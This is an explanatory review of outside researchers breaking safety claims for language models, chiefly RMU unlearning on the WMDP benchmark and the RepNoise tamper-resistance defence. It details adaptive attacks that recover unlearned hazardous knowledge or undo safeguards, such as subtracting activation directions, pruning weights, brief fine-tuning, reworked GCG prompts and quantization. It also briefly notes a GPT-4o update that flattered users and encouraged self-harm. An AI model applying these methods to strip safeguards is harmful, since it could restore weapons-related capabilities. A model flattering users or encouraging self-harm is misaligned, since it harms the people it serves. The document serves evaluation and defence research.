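# Independent breaks of unlearning, tamper-resistance and text-watermark safety claims

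## What a safety claim says, and what counts as breaking it

Companies and academic researchers make public claims about the safety of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some claim that a developer can remove dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, from a model that has already learned it. Some claim that a safeguard will keep working after a stranger deliberately alters the model. Others claim that software can tell text written by a model from text written by a person. Researchers outside the original teams have attacked claims of all three kinds, and most of the protections they attacked proved weaker than first reported. An independent break is a demonstration by such outside researchers that a claimed property fails.

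### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that define this calculation, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets their values, which then stay the same whatever a user types. Activations are the intermediate results that the layers compute for a particular text, so they change with every prompt. A checkpoint is one saved, released version of a model's weights.

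Claims that knowledge has been removed from a model are hard to verify, partly because researchers can't look up a fact in the weights as they could in a database. They mostly have to infer what the model knows from its answers or activations.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples. At each step, the computer compares the model's predictions with a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, and someone who wants to remove a safeguard uses the same procedure with different examples.

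Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, needs far less computer memory than full fine-tuning. A layer keeps many of its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of such a matrix W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains a correction, so that the layer computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B might be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096. W then holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The correction has rank at most 16 in this example, which limits how it can change W, but such a correction is often enough to teach a model new behaviour.

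How much of this an attacker can do depends on how the attacker reaches the model. Most people use a service, sending text to a company's computers and getting text back. The company can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, and change or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its weights. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

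Anyone who has a model's weights can switch off any filter that came with them and fine-tune the model in private, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. The distinction between open-weight and closed models is a little blurred, since some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through their service.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the whole model and can inspect its internal states, and "black-box" for one who can only send inputs and see outputs, with or without the probabilities the model assigned to them. Someone with an open-weight model has white-box access and can also change the model's weights.

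### A claim and its bounds

A safety claim that an outsider can test has three parts: a property, a threat model and a measurement. The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and change, and what resources they have. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example from image recognition: 90% accuracy against an attacker who can see everything about the classifier (full white-box access) and may change each colour value in an image by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice. The property is that the classifier still labels the image correctly, and the measurement is its accuracy on a set of test images.

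Safe makers have long worked this way, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cite one of their ratings as an example of a properly limited claim. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Elkins and Farrar (2000), in *Department of Defense Physical Security Equipment Guide*, list the tools as hand tools, picking tools, portable mechanical and electrical tools, grinding points, drills up to half an inch across, and devices that apply pressure. Power saws are added only at TL-30, and cutting torches at ratings above that. *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), from ULSE, the standards body of the testing company UL, limits the TL-15 test to the door and front face. American Security, a safe manufacturer, reports in *UL Rated Safes* that the testers see the drawings and engineering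 specifications beforehand and have about 20 minutes to plan, which makes them better informed than most burglars.

An attack breaks a safety claim only if it falls within the claim's threat model. For example, a safe rated TL-15 has a door that should resist drills and other common tools for 15 minutes. A burglar who drills through the door in twelve minutes shows that the rating was false. One who cuts through the back with a torch does not, though that attack may matter just as much to the owner. Athalye and colleagues make the same distinction. They attack each defence under the threat model its designers chose, and ask anyone who tests under a different one to say so explicitly. An attack from outside the threat model still shows how little the claim covers.

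The bounds also make the claim useful. Elkins and Farrar's table pairs TL-15 with contents worth up to $50,000, so a buyer can decide what to keep in the safe. Calling a safe "secure", or a model "tamper-resistant", without giving bounds doesn't help anyone make that kind of decision.

The measurement can mislead as badly as the threat model. Detectors show this most plainly, because a detector can catch a large share of bad items while also flagging many innocent ones. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items wrongly flagged; for a detector of AI-written text, it is the share of human-written texts called artificial. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested two detectors of manipulated images on a harder set of pictures than the detectors' designers had claimed they could handle. To catch 70% of the manipulated images, the detectors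 had to flag 40% of the ordinary ones. If a service received 10,000 images a day, ten of them manipulated, such a detector would catch seven and raise almost 4,000 false alarms.

### Average-case and worst-case protection

Qi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of protection that a safeguard on an open-weight model can offer. Average-case protection keeps an ordinary user from removing the safeguard by accident while fine-tuning the model for a harmless purpose. Worst-case protection, which keeps anyone from removing it on purpose, matters more when the feared harm is a weapon, since one successful removal is enough. A safeguard can offer good average-case protection and no worst-case protection.

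The difference affects how results are combined. Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks on a classifier, and each fools it on half of the test images. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone. But if the attacks succeed on different halves, an attacker who can try both will fool the classifier on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image and then averaging. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the classifier is correct on image x under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator should report mean over x of min over a of f(a(x)), rather than the more lenient min over a of mean over x of f(a(x)).

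A single working attack refutes a worst-case claim, but establishing the claim requires ruling out every attack the threat model allows. Experiments can't do that, and can only show that serious attempts have failed so far.

Researchers disagree about how much the difficulty of an attack should count. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, because a defence is no stronger if finding an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence should not be considered secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Casper and colleagues, writing about open-weight models, assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can hope for is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

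These positions are closer than they look. A safe that resists attack for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may ring or a guard may come by in that time. Nobody interrupts a person who has downloaded a model, so delay alone gives little protection. Making an attack harder protects the model only if the attack requires more money, data or skill than the attackers in question have. A developer who relies on this needs to say how much an attack requires and which attackers that would stop.

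### How adaptive attacks became the test

The practice of testing defences this way developed in research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier gives it the wrong label. Many researchers proposed defences and usually tested them against existing attacks. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to defeat.

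Carlini and Wagner took ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, from seven papers, and defeated all ten. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knows its design but not its trained parameters, and one who knows everything. Six of the ten did significantly worse than believed even against the unaware attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general attack. For the fully informed attacker, they wrote a new objective for each detector, so that the search for a misleading image also had to get past the detector. Against this attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

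In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that had been accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. White-box attacks usually follow the gradient, which tells the attacker how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences relied on spoiling the gradient, which stalled the usual attack but did not eliminate the misleading images it was looking for. Athalye and colleagues got around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model stated in its own paper.

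One of these defences randomly resized and padded every image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a broader attack, over many more random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over the random choices. The two defences that did not hide the gradient both relied on adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images, and their claims held up. One of those claims was only about 16% accuracy under attack, and the designers had already tested that defence with a strong attack.

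*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that got round all thirteen of the recent defences it studied, even though testing against adaptive attacks had become common. By its count, almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. The designers' adaptive attacks were often borrowed from the defeat of an earlier defence, with little thought about what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they report every defence they selected, whatever the outcome. They wrote to the designers of all thirteen beforehand, and in every case but one, where nobody answered, the designers accepted that the attack worked.

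Few defenses have held up since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names two that have, both with heavy limitations. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models and protects only against the kind of change used in training. Methods with mathematical guarantees usually cover only changes too small for the eye to detect.

The same cycle has repeated with language models. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

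### Claims about the weights and claims about the text

Refusal training, the usual safeguard in a language model, teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge largely in place. Qi and colleagues review work showing that a few steps of fine-tuning can undo this training. A developer who relies on refusal training alone has made no claim about what the model would know without it.

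Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge. A developer alters the model's weights using a forget set, data containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, data containing the knowledge to keep. RMU, for example, scrambles the model's activations on the forget set. Unlearning is usually measured with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Guessing scores 25%.

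However, a score near 25% could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model still has it but no longer produces it when asked in that form. Relearning, the recovery of unlearned knowledge through a small amount of further training, helps to distinguish the two. If the training text contains the answers, the attacker may have taught them to the model again. If the score recovers even though the text doesn't contain the answers, the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

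A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives deliberate changes to the model's weights or internal activations. A claim of tamper resistance therefore covers the released model and every altered version that an attacker could make within the threat model. There are very many such versions, since an attacker might fine-tune all the weights, fine-tune with LoRA, or delete selected weights. TAR is one of the best-known methods, and its designers considered only fine-tuning.

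A safety claim about a text watermark concerns the model's output rather than the model itself. The developer places a statistical pattern in the generated text, and a detector with a secret key can find it. Attackers may not need the model's weights, because they already have the text. They can try scrubbing, which removes the watermark while keeping the meaning, so that a machine's essay passes for a person's. They can also try spoofing, which produces text with someone else's watermark without using their key. Even a watermark that fully resists scrubbing may still be vulnerable to spoofing, so it could appear on libelous text that the developer's model never wrote.

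## Unlearning hazardous knowledge: RMU and its recovery

In March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues from more than twenty institutions released the WMDP benchmark and the unlearning method RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Researchers still use both to evaluate new unlearning methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, offers lower WMDP scores than RMU's as evidence for its new method.

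### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Specialists worked out how a malicious person might use a language model at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions on what that person would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000.

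The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous facts, not the facts themselves, because publishing those would have defeated the test's purpose. Some questions concern earlier research that a dangerous project would build on, and others deal with a neighbouring topic or a single component of a larger weapon. The team dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two more experts checked each question for sensitive material.

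Li and colleagues tested whether scores on WMDP, which asks about knowledge close to the hazardous kind, track hazardous knowledge itself. They had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge, but the test didn't cover cybersecurity or chemistry.

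Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be harmless, because knowing separate facts is different from combining them into the steps of a weapons project. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help, but that inference holds only if the model answers as well as it can. They guarded against one way this inference could fail, a model refusing to give an answer it has, by ignoring the model's written output and counting whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability. This doesn't help with RMU, which makes a model garble the question before it chooses a letter.

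### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes a model so that its activations become meaningless on text that touches on the hazardous subject and stay the same on other text. For biology, the forget set consists of scientific papers that the WMDP question writers drew on, and the retain set is ordinary Wikipedia text. The training doesn't include the WMDP questions.

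Before training starts, the computer draws a random vector u, a list of numbers as long as the activations at one chosen layer. This vector stays the same throughout. The computer also keeps a frozen copy of the original model. At each step it runs some forget-set text through the model and measures how far the activations at the chosen layer lie from u, scaled by a constant c. It then runs some retain-set text through and measures how far the activations have drifted from those of the frozen copy. Training adjusts the weights to shrink both distances. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, in this form:

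L = mean over forget-set texts of (1/n) Σ ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α × mean over retain-set texts of (1/n) Σ ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

The index t runs over the n tokens (words or fragments of words) in a text, M(t) is the activation vector for token t in the model being trained, and M₀(t) is the same vector in the frozen copy. The constant α sets how much the retain set counts. Suppose each activation vector had only two numbers, the model produced (3, 1) for a token in a virology paper, and c·u were (−4, 6). The squared distance would be 7² + 5² = 74, and training would change the weights until the activation came close to (−4, 6). It would do the same for every other token in the forget set, so later layers would receive nearly the same meaningless input whatever the question was.

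RMU also alters only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, all of them early. The loss doesn't depend on what the later layers store, so training doesn't erase facts from them.

An earlier version of the method, which Li and colleagues called CUT, tried to make the model more like a novice. It subtracted the model's activations for a prompt about being an expert in a subject from those for a prompt about being a novice, then pushed forget-set activations in the resulting direction. With CUT, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Three competing methods did much worse. One lowered the biology score to 45.2%, and the other two left it above 55% while lowering the MMLU score by at least 13 points.

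The average hides sharp drops on MMLU's questions in two neighbouring subjects, virology and computer security, where the method removed introductory knowledge along with the hazardous kind. Scores in college biology and computer science changed little.

### What its designers claimed and conceded

Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for companies that keep their weights private. They assume an attacker with black-box access through an API. If customers can also fine-tune the model through the API, the company could apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before deploying the model, which should remove any hazardous knowledge the customer had added.

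They also made the stronger claim that the method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". To test this, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer directly from the model's activations, on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. At every layer, it did only slightly better than guessing.

Their other robustness test used GCG, an automated search that repeatedly adjusts a string of characters added to a prompt until the model gives the answer the attacker wants. They ran it on Yi-34B with one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a GPU. Two questions are weak evidence, and the attack wasn't adaptive, meaning it wasn't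 designed to get around this particular defense.

Łucki and colleagues report that the original work on RMU itself showed one weakness of the method, that fine-tuning on the entire forget set brings the hazardous knowledge back. This result is ambiguous because the forget set includes papers used to write the test questions, so fine-tuning may have taught the model the answers from scratch.

### The attacks from ETH Zurich and Princeton

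Łucki and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining unlearning as having failed if anyone can recover significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that contains little or no information about the target knowledge. Their attacker can read and change the weights, intervene in the activations, and compare the unlearned model with the original or an equivalent.

They attacked the public RMU checkpoint of Zephyr-7B and made two more versions of Zephyr-7B for comparison. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), a general-purpose unlearning method. The simplest way to unlearn a text is to run training in reverse, changing the weights to make the text less probable. But a probability can always go lower, so the weights keep changing and the model soon breaks down. NPO makes these changes shrink as unlearning proceeds. Let r be the probability that the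 model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where β is a constant. This loss flattens out as r falls from 1 towards 0. Plain NPO still wrecked the model in their first attempts, so they added a term that rewards good predictions on the retain set.

The other version had ordinary safety training. Unlearning is supposed to be better than teaching a model to refuse, so a fair test compares it with a model that only learned to refuse. This version was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses to the same question and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. For hazardous questions, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was the correct answer.

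The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the WMDP-Bio biology questions. The table gives the scores of the three altered versions, first under direct questioning and then under six attacks.

| Accuracy on WMDP-Bio (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
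| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Optimised prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

Removing directions from the model's activations worked best against RMU. Łucki and colleagues ran hazardous questions through the original model and the RMU model and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer to find the direction in which RMU shifts the model. While the RMU model was answering, they subtracted the part of its activations in that direction, without changing any weights. Accuracy returned to 64.7%, marginally above the original, and the MMLU score stayed at 57.3%. The comparison with the original model could leak some of the answers, but they still reached 54.6% when they estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone. Arditi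 and Chughtai had earlier reached 54.2% by removing a single direction at every layer.

The deletion attack removed weights that mattered on hazardous text but not on MMLU. For RMU, these were 0.9% of the weights, and removing them raised accuracy from 29.9% to 54.0%. Deleting weights can't teach a model biology, so RMU had probably installed a small mechanism that blocked access to the knowledge.

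The prompt attack reworks GCG, which had failed in the RMU designers' own test. Once RMU's scrambling starts, it continues through the rest of the text, so a string placed after the question comes too late. Łucki and colleagues put the string before the question and optimised it to keep the model's activations close to the original's, so that the scrambling wouldn't start. The best string, optimised on only six questions, raised accuracy on the full WMDP-Bio to 53.9%. They also caution that noise in the activations can stall a standard GCG search, which makes a noise-based method look more robust than it is. Several of the image-classifier defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 had looked strong for much the same reason.

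This recovery is less complete than the score suggests. Some strings got the RMU model talking normally again, but its answers to WMDP questions were often wrong and overconfident. The strings that produced the best multiple-choice scores didn't necessarily restore its ability to hold a conversation, and a malicious user would need the model to both converse and answer correctly.

Reading answers from intermediate layers recovered almost no hazardous knowledge from the RMU model, which agrees with the designers' probe results. Łucki and colleagues found that in the original Zephyr-7B the right answer becomes readable around layer 19. RMU scrambles the activations at layers 5 to 7, so the answer never forms in the unlearned model for a probe to find. The probe experiment was sound, but it tested the activations and so missed the facts that remained in the weights.

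### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

The fine-tuning result is the clearest evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the model. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set raised RMU's accuracy from 29.9% to 61.6%, recovering 92% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. That is about 400 more correct answers on a 1,273-question test. The retain set is general biology, designed to exclude the hazardous material. Ten such texts can't contain the answers to 400 specialised questions, so the answers must have been in the weights already, and the training only had to undo whatever kept the model from using them. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the knowledge in all three versions.

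If the same training had failed to recover the knowledge, that would prove much less, since another attack might still succeed. Recovery is also weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning when the training data is closer to the target, because the model might work out some hazardous answers from related facts it has just learned.

The DPO model gives a smaller example of a low score that holds only in a narrow setting. Chat models normally receive questions in special formatting that marks who is speaking. In an early attempt, Łucki and colleagues trained a DPO version only with this formatting. It scored 28.7% on WMDP-Bio with the formatting and 46.8% without it, so the training had suppressed the knowledge in one setting without removing it.

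NPO held up best of the three methods. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning with NPO, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

They ran the same attacks on the cybersecurity questions but gave those results little weight. Zephyr-7B knew less about cybersecurity, scoring 42.6% before unlearning and 27.7% after RMU, a gap of about 15 points, compared with about 35 for biology. A five-point shift caused by the choice of prompt or training run would be a seventh of the biology gap but a third of the cybersecurity gap. One attack on the NPO model lowered its MMLU score to 25.6%, which is chance level, so its result showed only that the attack had damaged the model. For RMU, three of the attacks returned accuracy to between 41% and 42%, so these results at least point in the same direction as those for biology.

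Researchers usually define complete forgetting by comparison with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, use that standard and distinguish it from two weaker results, in which the model no longer says something or its internal representation of it has faded. None of the families of methods they reviewed achieves complete forgetting, and they think anything less is not a meaningful defence when the knowledge is hazardous.

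Even completely removing hazardous knowledge from a model might not make it safe. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it keeps. A model that has lost one chemical procedure may still know enough chemistry to work it out again or find another route. If this is right, removing facts and removing abilities are different goals, and WMDP mainly measures the first.

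### Other routes to the same knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024) divided the facts to be unlearned into two groups that share as little information as possible, and unlearned both. They then fine-tuned the model on one group, as an attacker would, and tested it on the other. The training data is hazardous, as a real attacker's might be, but it can't contain the tested facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work, which covered RMU and two other methods, found recovery rates above 88%.

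Xiao and colleagues used the same design with RMU on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and the attack raised it back to 54.6%. On biology, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and recovered to 49.8%. These independent figures are useful, but this version of RMU damaged the model badly, lowering MMLU from 65.1% to 52.8% in the cybersecurity case and 45.5% in the biology case. It was therefore a cruder edit than the one RMU's designers released, and it still didn't remove the knowledge.

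Hu and colleagues, also in 2024, showed that harmless text can bring back unlearned knowledge. They called this benign relearning. According to *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), these two studies together restored the knowledge in most unlearned models through brief fine-tuning on independent or even harmless data from the same field. Xiao and colleagues cite further work in which fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose accidentally undid unlearning. The failure is therefore worse than the worst-case results alone suggest, because someone who adapts an unlearned model for a hospital or a law firm may unintentionally restore the hazardous knowledge.

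Quantization can undo unlearning without any training. People who run models on small computers often round the weights to fewer digits to save memory. If a weight was 0.31 before unlearning and 0.33 after it, rounding to one decimal place makes both 0.3, which erases the effect of unlearning on that weight. Methods that change the weights as little as possible, to protect the model's other abilities, are the most vulnerable. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al.) reported this problem.

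These studies mostly tried one kind of attack. Che and colleagues tested eight methods for removing capabilities, including RMU, against a series of existing attacks, and found all eight vulnerable to varying degrees. Łucki and colleagues note that these attacks were off-the-shelf, whereas their own were adaptive. A method that did relatively well in Che's tests might therefore do worse against an attacker who had studied it.

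### Whether the stated threat model excuses RMU

RMU's designers assumed a black-box attacker, and Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacker has far more access. Most of their attacks fall outside the claim, because customers who reach a model through an API can't subtract directions from its activations or delete its weights. The evidence against RMU from prompts alone is weaker. Doshi and Stickland used techniques such as putting worked examples in the prompt and recovered only moderate amounts of the unlearned knowledge. So the narrow claim that a customer who simply asks an RMU model about these subjects will get poor answers has held up fairly well.

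RMU holds up less well once customers can fine-tune the model. A company might screen customers' training data for hazardous material, but the screening would not flag ten texts on general biology. The company would have to repeat the unlearning after every customer's training run, as the original proposal envisaged, and none of these studies tested how well repeated unlearning works.

The objection doesn't save the wider claim. Li and colleagues said that their method does more than mask the information. That is a claim about the inside of the model, and they supported it with probes that read activations and a prompt search that needs the weights. Since they relied on white-box tests, they can hardly rule out better ones. The reworked prompt search also stays within the conditions of their experiment, because it changes only the input. And the RMU version of Zephyr-7B is an open-weight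 model, so anyone who downloads it has the access that Łucki and colleagues assumed for an attacker.

### RepSelect and MCU

Two unlearning methods from 2026 are based on nearly the same proposed explanation of why unlearned knowledge is easy to recover. Activations vary a lot along a few directions, the strong principal components, and only slightly along most others, the weak ones. Sondej and colleagues found that on hazardous biology text, the strongest components carry common English words and broad terms such as "virus", which also appear in ordinary text, while the weak ones carry specific facts. Existing methods make many of their changes along the strong components, and an attacker's fine-tuning reverses those changes because it also acts largely along the strong components.

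Sondej and colleagues simulated an attack and found that, within the components they analysed, 34% of the attacker's change to the weights fell along the 50 strongest. Between 33% and 41% of the changes made by the older unlearning methods fell there too, compared with about 6% for RepSelect. RepSelect computes the weight change that would make the forget set less probable, finds its 512 strongest components, and shrinks each one in proportion to its strength before applying the update. A component 100 times as strong as the weakest of the 512 is reduced to 1% of its size. Components outside the 512 are not shrunk.

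In Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), Xiao and colleagues instead remove the strong components from the activations before computing the loss, so that the loss acts mainly along the weak ones. They also derive an approximate formula for how much of the change an attacker reverses along a given component: 1 − exp(−cσ²T), where σ² is the component's variance, T is the number of training steps, and c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1 for a strong component, an attacker reverses 95% of the change in 30 steps. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, 30 steps reverse 3%, and reversing 95% takes 3,000 steps.

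Read that way, the formula implies a delay, which a person with a downloaded copy of the model can wait out. Xiao and colleagues also argue that more steps wouldn't help, because an attacker's training examples pull in different directions along the weak components and cancel out. If that holds in practice, it matters more than the delay.

MCU's gains come largely from combining it with an earlier technique, CIR (Sondej and Yang, 2025). Xiao and colleagues tested both on the cybersecurity questions with an unlearning method called MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original values. The unaltered model scored 57.6%. After Deeb and Roger's attack, the model unlearned with MLP Breaking alone recovered to 55.8%. Adding MCU lowered this to 52.0%, adding CIR to 37.2%, and adding both to 31.6%, with almost no loss on MMLU. MCU made hardly any difference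 when added to RMU alone (53.9%, against 54.6% without it). The attack is general and uses no knowledge of how MCU works.

Sondej and colleagues built an adaptive attack that estimates which components RepSelect avoids and concentrates the attacker's training on the rest, where RepSelect made its changes. With Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP-Bio, the model's probability of correct answers was 0.017 after unlearning. It rose to 0.033 under ordinary fine-tuning but only to 0.023 under the adaptive attack. They infer that knowing the defence gives an attacker no advantage.

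That seems too strong. An attacker who knows the defence can always choose ordinary fine-tuning, so an adaptive attack that does worse than fine-tuning shows only that the attack was poorly designed. Tramèr and colleagues found the same weakness in many of the adaptive attacks that designers ran on their own image classifiers. This attack was also tested on only two models and two datasets, a limit that Sondej and colleagues acknowledge.

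The headline figure from Sondej and colleagues also needs careful reading. After a fine-tuning attack, the drop in the probability of harmful answers was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best older method. But they stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount, and within that limit NPO and RMU barely changed the biology answers, so a large ratio can still mean a modest effect. On a set of responses that encourage cruelty to animals, RepSelect left the probability of each token only 13% below the original after the attack. They argue that this compounds, since 0.87 to the 50th power is about 0.001, which makes a 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely. This is true of one exact wording, but an attacker would accept any wording that conveys the same thing.

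The CIR result is the closest these results come to an outside check on RepSelect. CIR works on the same principle and was created by two of RepSelect's three authors, but a different group tested it. Under attack, CIR's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 20.2% to 37.2%, a substantial but far from full recovery. However, Xiao and colleagues were building on CIR and had no reason to look for the attack that would defeat it. Sondej and colleagues have invited others to design new adaptive attacks on RepSelect, and RMU's record is a good reason to wait for the results before relying on RepSelect for an open-weight release.

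## Tamper-resistant training: TAR and RepNoise re-tested

RMU's designers intended it for companies that keep their weights private. Two other teams soon made the bolder claim that a safeguard can survive in a model that anyone can download and fine-tune. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed RepNoise in *Representation Noising*. It trains a model so that fine-tuning can't easily make it answer harmful questions. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and used it mainly to restrict weapons-related knowledge.

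Qi and colleagues, a group from Princeton and Google, then attacked the released checkpoints of both methods, and both safeguards failed. They chose these methods because each team had defined its threat model and what would count as failure, and Qi's group kept its attacks within those threat models.

### RepNoise: turning harmful activations into noise

The attacker starts with a chat model that refuses harmful requests and fine-tunes it on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. The developer can't intervene once the weights are public. The attack succeeds if the model's score on a harmfulness measure rises above a threshold the developer has chosen. Rosati and colleagues call a defence viable if reaching that threshold takes more training than the attacker can carry out. They also require the defended model to stay useful, resist harmful examples not included in the defence training,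 and remain trainable on harmless tasks.

They started from evidence that ordinary safety training routes around harmful abilities and leaves them in place. RepNoise tries to remove them before release by fine-tuning the model to reduce this loss:

L = L_stability + α × L_noise − β × L_ascent

L_stability is the model's prediction error on harmless text, so keeping it low preserves the model's abilities. L_ascent is the prediction error on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises this error, which makes harmful answers less probable. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, so lowering it removes their structure. The constants α and β weight the noise and ascent terms. RMU pushes activations at one layer towards a single fixed vector, whereas RepNoise pushes them towards random noise at every layer.

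Most of RepNoise's resistance to attack comes from its noise term. Rosati and colleagues trained a version without it, and most of their attacks made that version about as harmful as an undefended model. Training without the noise term had changed mainly the last layers, so the earlier ones still carried the information an attacker needed. The full RepNoise training spread its changes more evenly across the layers. RepNoise stopped working entirely when they kept the earliest layers fixed during the defence training.

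The RepNoise paper tested its full method by fine-tuning a defended Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset, at three learning rates. A classifier rated the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model averaged 0.05 before the attacks and between 0.47 and 0.74 after them. The RepNoise model stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, and its MMLU score fell by only one point.

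Qi and colleagues loosely describe this result as a model still refusing over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. The original figures are average classifier scores, not counts of refusals.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that RepNoise wasn't yet a comprehensive defence and that a thorough search for better attack settings could still defeat it. Higher learning rates, more data, or harmful questions from a different collection could break it. The last is the most serious weakness, since a real attacker has no reason to use the developer's collection. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such attacks and defences, suggests that the problem isn't limited to RepNoise, since other defences that developers apply before release also weaken as the share of harmful data in the attack grows.

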